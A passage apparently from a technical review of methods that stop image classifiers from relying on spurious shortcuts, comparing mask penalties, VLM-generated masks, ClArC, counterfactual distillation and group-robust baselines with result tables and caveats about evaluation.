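| Skin images with real coloured patches | 82.0 / 51.7 | 72.5 / 63.0 | 85.7 / 66.7 | 85.4 / 71.5 |
| Plant images | 70.8 / 52.5 | 74.5 / 64.8 | 79.6 / 79.2 | 82.7 / 82.3 |

The original penalty produced most of the improvement on DecoyMNIST, and the robust versions added to it. The robust versions helped more on the film-review and plant data. However, the certified version's accuracy dropped quickly when the researchers changed the number of layers, and they report no results for it on the larger pre-trained networks, BERT and ResNet-18.

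Ghitu and colleagues also varied the share of training images that had masks. On DecoyMNIST, the share made almost no difference to the methods that used weight decay when it was left at its usual setting. Some of the improvement that researchers credit to masks may therefore come from weight decay, the third term of the loss. The certified version used no weight decay on DecoyMNIST and failed only when no images had masks.

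Masks that were too large did the most harm, because they trained the network to ignore useful pixels, while masks that were slightly too small did little harm. A designer with limited time should therefore mark fewer images, but mark them carefully.

### Letting a vision-language model draw the masks

Experts such as doctors rarely have time to mark images one by one. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, ask them for one written description of each class instead. A vision-language model, which can interpret both pictures and text, turns these descriptions into masks:

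1. The method picks the training images about which the classifier is most certain, on the assumption that shortcuts are easy to learn and produce confident answers.
2. It computes a SHAP heatmap for each image, keeps the positive scores, and divides the image into a few regions according to where those scores are concentrated.
3. The vision-language model receives the image, the regions, the correct label and the expert's description, and explains whether each region is relevant to the class.
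4. A language model turns each explanation into a yes or no. The irrelevant regions become the mask.
5. The classifier trains further with the "right for the right reasons" loss on these images, mixed with ordinary training images so that it does not forget what it had learned correctly.

For DecoyMNIST, the researchers used 256 images with three regions each, and GPT-4o served as both models. In their example, GPT-4o correctly rejected the corner with the grey patch. They also applied the method to knee X-rays, where a classifier had learned to use a hospital tag. They report that the method reduced reliance on spurious features in synthetic and real data.

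This saves experts considerable time, since a radiologist can describe an arthritic knee once instead of marking hundreds of X-rays. But the vision-language model judges only regions drawn from the heatmap, so if the heatmap misses the shortcut, the mask will too. And if a region contains both a tag and part of the joint, a single yes-or-no answer cannot be right for both.

### Removing a direction inside the network

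A colour cast covers the whole image, so no mask can separate it from the tissue, but the network may still represent it in a way that a designer can isolate. Each layer turns an image into a list of numbers, its *activations*, and a cue often shifts these numbers in a consistent direction. A *concept activation vector* estimates that direction. The *Class Artifact Compensation* (ClArC) methods use this vector to remove the cue's influence.

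To find the direction for a tag, the designer needs some images she knows are tagged and others she knows are untagged. She can train a linear classifier to tell them apart and use its weights, but those weights may also pick out suppressors. Pahde and colleagues describe a more robust estimate, which amounts to subtracting the average activations of untagged images from those of tagged ones. All the images should have the same label. Otherwise, the direction would also include signs of illness, because tagged patients are more often ill.

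*Projective* ClArC inserts an extra step into the network. If a is an image's activations, v the direction scaled to length 1, and z the average activations of the untagged images, the step replaces a with

a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v

This gives every image the amount of "tag" that an average untagged image has. If tagged images score about 5 along v and untagged ones about 1, they all now score 1. *Augmentative* ClArC instead gives every image the tagged average, much like pasting the tag onto every picture. The later layers then need more training, because every image would otherwise look tagged and therefore ill. *Right Reason* ClArC leaves the activations alone and adds a penalty to the loss:

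penalty = λ · (gradient of the output with respect to a, in the direction v)²

This resembles the penalty on forbidden pixels, but it applies to a direction inside the network, so the cue need not have a location.

All of these methods can damage legitimate features. If a lung opacity also raises the score along v by 2, projection removes that 2 as well. A *reactive* version limits the damage by correcting only images that seem to contain the cue. Pahde and colleagues tested both versions on images of the digestive tract with planted timestamps. The model classified 83% of clean images correctly with plain projection and 97% with the reactive version. On skin images with a planted black circle, the model with the reactive version classified 87% of clean images correctly but only 60% when images of every class had the circle, so the repair was far from complete.

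### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

*Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) makes new training images that contradict the shortcut. An image generator alters each training image slightly until the classifier's prediction changes. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then decides whether the true label has changed too.

Suppose the generator adds a tag to a healthy patient's untagged X-ray, and the classifier's prediction changes to "ill". The teacher still labels the image "healthy" because the lungs look healthy, and the image goes into the training data with that label. This adds an example to the nearly empty group of tagged X-rays from healthy patients. If the generator had added a convincing opacity instead, the teacher would also have labelled the image "ill", and the method would have discarded it. The classifier then trains on the enlarged dataset.

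Unlike the ClArC methods, CFKD does not require anyone to name the shortcut or say which images contain it. It can also work when the shortcut matches the label in every training image. But it needs a good image generator and a lot of computation, which increases with the number of classes.

### Five repairs compared

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD, projective ClArC and Right Reason ClArC with two methods that don't use attributions or other explanations. *Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO) trains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors.

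They deliberately made the task hard by using small datasets with strong shortcuts:

| Dataset | What the network should use | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | The person's expression | How opaque a watermark is |
| Blond | Hair colour | The person's sex |
| Camelyon17 | Signs of cancer in tissue | The hospital's colour cast |
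| Follicles | Layers of cells around an ovarian follicle | The follicle's size |

Each of the first four datasets had two versions, each with 800 training images and 200 validation images for choosing settings. In the *symmetric* version, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of images in both classes, so each of the two minority groups had eight training images and two validation images. In the *asymmetric* version, the shortcut was evenly split in one class but took the same value in 98% of images in the other, which left one minority group. Follicles, with 1,507 images, kept its natural imbalance. The test sets were larger for the first four datasets, and most had equal numbers of images from each group.

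Every repair started from the same biased network, a ResNet-18. The ClArC methods, DFR and Group DRO received the true group labels. Each cell gives average group accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

| Dataset | No repair | DFR | Group DRO | Projective ClArC | Right Reason ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
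| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
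| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
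| Mean | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

CFKD had the best average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets, and it was the only method that helped much on average with the blond-hair task. It led Right Reason ClArC by about five points in average group accuracy but only three in worst-group accuracy, where it came first on four datasets. It did not help on the asymmetric Camelyon17 data, where its worst-group accuracy fell by six points. The researchers could not find out why, because judging the altered tissue images would have required an expert.

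The comparison also favoured CFKD in some ways. Its teacher was a second network, rather than a person, trained on data without the spurious correlation, and a designer who had such a network could use it directly. Both researchers have also co-written papers on CFKD. The two baselines were handicapped because the biased network already classified most of their training images correctly, including those from minority groups, which left few errors to learn from. DFR's inventors recommend fresh images for this reason, but here it reused 32 training images for every dataset except Follicles. On Follicles, where it had 372 images, it came a close second on average group accuracy and first on worst-group accuracy. CFKD's lead is therefore good evidence of an advantage on very small, strongly biased datasets, but that advantage may not hold where minority examples are easier to find.

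### Finding the groups and choosing the settings

A designer will rarely have the true group labels that four of the five methods need. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them by sorting heatmaps with SpRAy, and got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they usually drew the clusters by hand on a plot, and they already knew which shortcut they were looking for.

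The labels were nearly perfect for Squares. In the symmetric Smiling data, SpRAy assigned 30 unsmiling faces to the group with an opaque watermark, but only six belonged there. In Camelyon17 it picked out a black bar in a few images, and in the Blond data it grouped people by background colour. Those may have been real shortcuts too, but they were not the ones the researchers were trying to label.

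Wrong labels could make a repair harmful. On Follicles, Right Reason ClArC raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with the labels from SpRAy.

The second obstacle was choosing settings for the ClArC methods, such as which layer to correct and how strong to make the penalty. The researchers chose the combination with the best average group accuracy on the validation images, but in the symmetric datasets, only four of those images came from minority groups. A network that is right half the time on such images has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. If a designer tries 100 settings that are no better than this, about six will get all four right by luck.

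For the asymmetric Blond data, projective ClArC did best on the validation images when it corrected layer 1, but best on the test images when it corrected layer 6. On Follicles, changing only how the direction was estimated would have raised its test result from 76.6% to 81.1%, but the worse choice scored higher on the validation images. DFR and Group DRO had fewer settings to choose, so there were fewer chances to pick one that scored well on the validation images by luck.

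More minority examples would help with both problems. The typical random error in a group's accuracy is about 35 percentage points with two validation images and about seven with 50. Collecting a few dozen X-rays of tagged healthy patients may therefore be more useful than trying another repair method.

### Does penalising wrong reasons teach the right ones?

Tao and Shokri object that a network can stop using the wrong evidence without learning to use the right evidence. They add that the two parts of the loss can pull the network's weights in opposite directions, which slows or stops learning.

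An alternative is to mark the right evidence, such as the beak that distinguishes two similar species of bird. Training then alternates between two steps. In the first, the network trains on the labels as usual. In the second, it processes a copy of the image that shows only the marked region, and an added layer learns to make the features of the full image resemble those of the copy.

The researchers tested what the networks had learned by using new shapes that followed the same rule. Networks trained to tell whether a triangle pointed up or down had to do the same for pentagons cut from the middle of triangles. Networks trained on simple drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round ones had to tell triangles from circles. Across 14 combinations of task, sample size and class balance, the original gradient penalty beat ordinary training in five, while the new method did best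 in 13. For example, with 100 triangles split evenly between the classes, accuracy on pentagons was 67% after ordinary training, 61% with the gradient penalty and 86% with the new method.

The training images in these 14 comparisons contained no planted shortcut, so the results do not show that penalties fail against a known one. On DecoyMNIST, which has a planted shortcut, the original penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 22% to 85%. But the objection does explain the penalty's poor result on the skin images with real coloured patches, where average group accuracy fell from 82.0% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues found that this network had become insensitive to the whole image, including the lesion, and a network can satisfy the penalty perfectly by responding to nothing.

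### When another shortcut takes over

In a 2023 study cited by Ghitu and colleagues, *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li and others found that when images contain several shortcuts, reducing a network's reliance on some can increase its reliance on the rest. The columns and concepts in the previous section behaved similarly.

They reply that this is mainly a problem of identifying shortcuts, since a penalty can cover every one that has been marked. That is true, but the designer must first find them all, and people often miss shortcuts they haven't been told about. Delzer and Bender tested one shortcut at a time, so their results do not show how often a repaired network switched to another shortcut like the black bar in Camelyon17.

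Worst-group accuracy may not reveal that a network has switched from one shortcut to another. Suppose the X-rays also differ in the darkness of their borders, and the border matches the label for 80% of patients in every group. A network that switches from the tag to the border will score 80% in all four groups, so its worst-group accuracy will rise from 0% to 80% even though it has learned nothing about lungs. To detect this, the designer needs groups based on the border as well, or external data in which the border no longer matches the label.

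### Why a clean heatmap is weak evidence

A heatmap that no longer highlights the tag after a repair is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the network has stopped using the tag. Koebler and colleagues show a pair of heatmaps, from before and after a repair, in which the attribution moves from the grey patch to the digit. However, a penalty on gradients trains the network to have small gradients at the tag, so a gradient heatmap will look clean there even if the network still uses the tag, as in the earlier example of the score that rises and then stays flat. The heatmap would also be blank there for a network that ignored the whole image or had switched to a cue elsewhere.

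A different attribution method is a somewhat better check, because training did not optimise its scores directly. Interventions, such as pasting in the tag, are better still, and so is measuring accuracy on the minority groups, provided that the designer did not use those images for training or for choosing settings. Tests like the pentagons are stricter, because a network that has stopped using the tag will still fail them unless it has also learned the right rule.
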